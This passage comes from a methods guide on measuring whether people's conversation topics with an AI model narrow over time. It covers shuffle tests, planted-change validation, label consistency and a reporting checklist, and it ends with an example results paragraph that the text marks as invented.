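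Shuffling whole weeks or projects is safer than shuffling individual conversations. When the researcher shuffles the 80 conversations individually, all 20 about travel land in the first half only about once in 26 million shuffles, which makes the narrowing seem certain. When the researcher shuffles whole weeks, both travel weeks land in the first half 21% of the time, so the person may just have had two trips to plan early on.

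Lee and colleagues restricted their shuffles for a similar reason. The share of readers assigned to the AI group varied from day to day, so they shuffled group labels only among readers who had first searched on the same day.

Shuffles can also test a whole grid of specifications at once. Suppose 120 of the 144 specifications show narrowing. The researcher runs 1,000 shuffled versions of the data through all 144 and counts how many versions show narrowing in at least 120. If 8 of the 1,000 do, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Unlike a simple count of significant results, this test accounts for the fact that the specifications share the same data.

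A shuffle test can't detect labelling errors that change over time. If late conversations have more accurate labels, shuffling spreads those conversations evenly over both windows. This removes the false trend from the shuffled histories but not from the real one, where it looks like narrowing.

### Planting a known change

A planted-change test shows whether the method can find narrowing that is really there.

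1. Choose people with long histories and have human readers sort their conversations by topic.
2. Divide each person's conversations at random into an artificial early window and an artificial late one, so that no time trend remains.
3. Remove all conversations on half of the topics from the late window. Replace them with spare conversations by the same person on the other topics, so that the window keeps its size.
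4. Run the whole measurement, from segmentation to estimator, and compare the measured fall with the planted one.

If the person used ten topics equally, the planted fall is from 10 effective topics to 5, or 0.693 nats. If the scheme has 40 topics and the labelling model gives 30% of conversations a random label, the measured number of effective topics in long windows would fall from 21.8 to 14.8, or 0.387 nats. The method would then recover only 56% of the narrowing, so a study that used it and found no significant change couldn't rule out a moderate one.

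The topics in the first step should come from people, not from the model under test. If the model's labels are used to choose which conversations to remove, the test can't reveal the model's mistakes, because the planted change will match those labels exactly.

The researcher should also run the method with no planted change, to see how often it reports a false one, and with several smaller changes, to find the smallest it reliably detects. These tests are somewhat optimistic because real people rarely drop half of their topics overnight, and a gradual drift to related subjects is harder to detect.

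### Keeping labels comparable over time

Embeddings, like topic labels, need to come from one fixed model. Spotify retrains its song embeddings every day, so a listener's score could change even if they play the same music. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by using the embeddings from the last day of their dataset.

Checking that a fixed model is equally accurate in every period takes a fairly large sample of human labels. If accuracy is around 80%, about 120 human-labelled conversations per period give a margin of error of 10 percentage points for the difference between two periods. A margin of 5 points takes about 490 per period.

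### What to report

Lee and colleagues' paper is a good example of detailed reporting. It shows that raising the topic model's minimum cluster size from 300 to 700 articles reduced the number of topics from 126 to 62 and the share of outliers from 36% to 30%. It also gives the share of each group's content that has a topic. Software can make it easier to report several measures. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), for example, computes both traditional diversity measures and measures based on democratic theory for the same recommendations.

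A study of narrowing in chat histories should report at least the following:

- **Unit:** what received a topic label, and how the researcher found its boundaries.
- **Label source and version:** the topic list, clustering settings or prompt, the exact model version, and its accuracy in each period.
- **Number of topics:** how many the scheme contains at each level.
- **Outliers:** the share of units without a topic or under "other" in each window, and how the analysis treats them.
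- **Window:** its length and position, and which parts of the history it leaves out.
- **Conversations per window:** the typical number in the first and last windows, and any step that makes them equal.
- **Estimator:** the formula, any correction and the base of the logarithm.
- **Two or more granularities:** the change in entropy and the effective number of topics at each.
- **Individual and pooled results:** the average change per person, and the change for everyone together.

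The following results paragraph is invented to show how these details fit together.

> In this invented example, a study followed 240 people for at least a year and compared the first and last three months of each person's history, leaving out the first two weeks as a trial period. One fixed version of a language model divided the threads into stretches on a single subject and assigned each stretch to one of 30 subjects and one of 400 subtopics nested within them. It found no suitable topic for 3% of stretches in the first window and 4% in the last, and the study counted these as one extra topic at both levels. Human readers agreed with 88% of 150 labels from the first window and 86% of 150 from the last. The windows held a median of 62 and 48 stretches, and the study used repeated random draws to reduce each person's larger window to the size of the smaller one. Individual plug-in entropy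 barely changed for subjects, from 1.79 to 1.81 nats (6.0 to 6.1 effective subjects; 95% confidence interval for the change −0.04 to 0.08). For subtopics, it fell from 2.94 to 2.77 nats (18.9 to 16.0 effective subtopics; 95% confidence interval for the change −0.24 to −0.10), so average entropy within a subject fell from 1.15 to 0.96 nats. With everyone pooled at equal weight, entropy stayed at 3.02 nats for subjects and rose from 5.31 to 5.33 nats for subtopics. Only 2 of 1,000 shuffles of whole weeks produced as large a fall in individual subtopic entropy, and when a halving was planted in the data, the method recovered 71% of it. Across 144 specifications, 67 of the 72 with 100 or 400 topics showed narrowing, compared with 33 of the 72 with 10 or 30. People covered about as many subjects as before but explored each one less widely. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether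 the assistant caused this.
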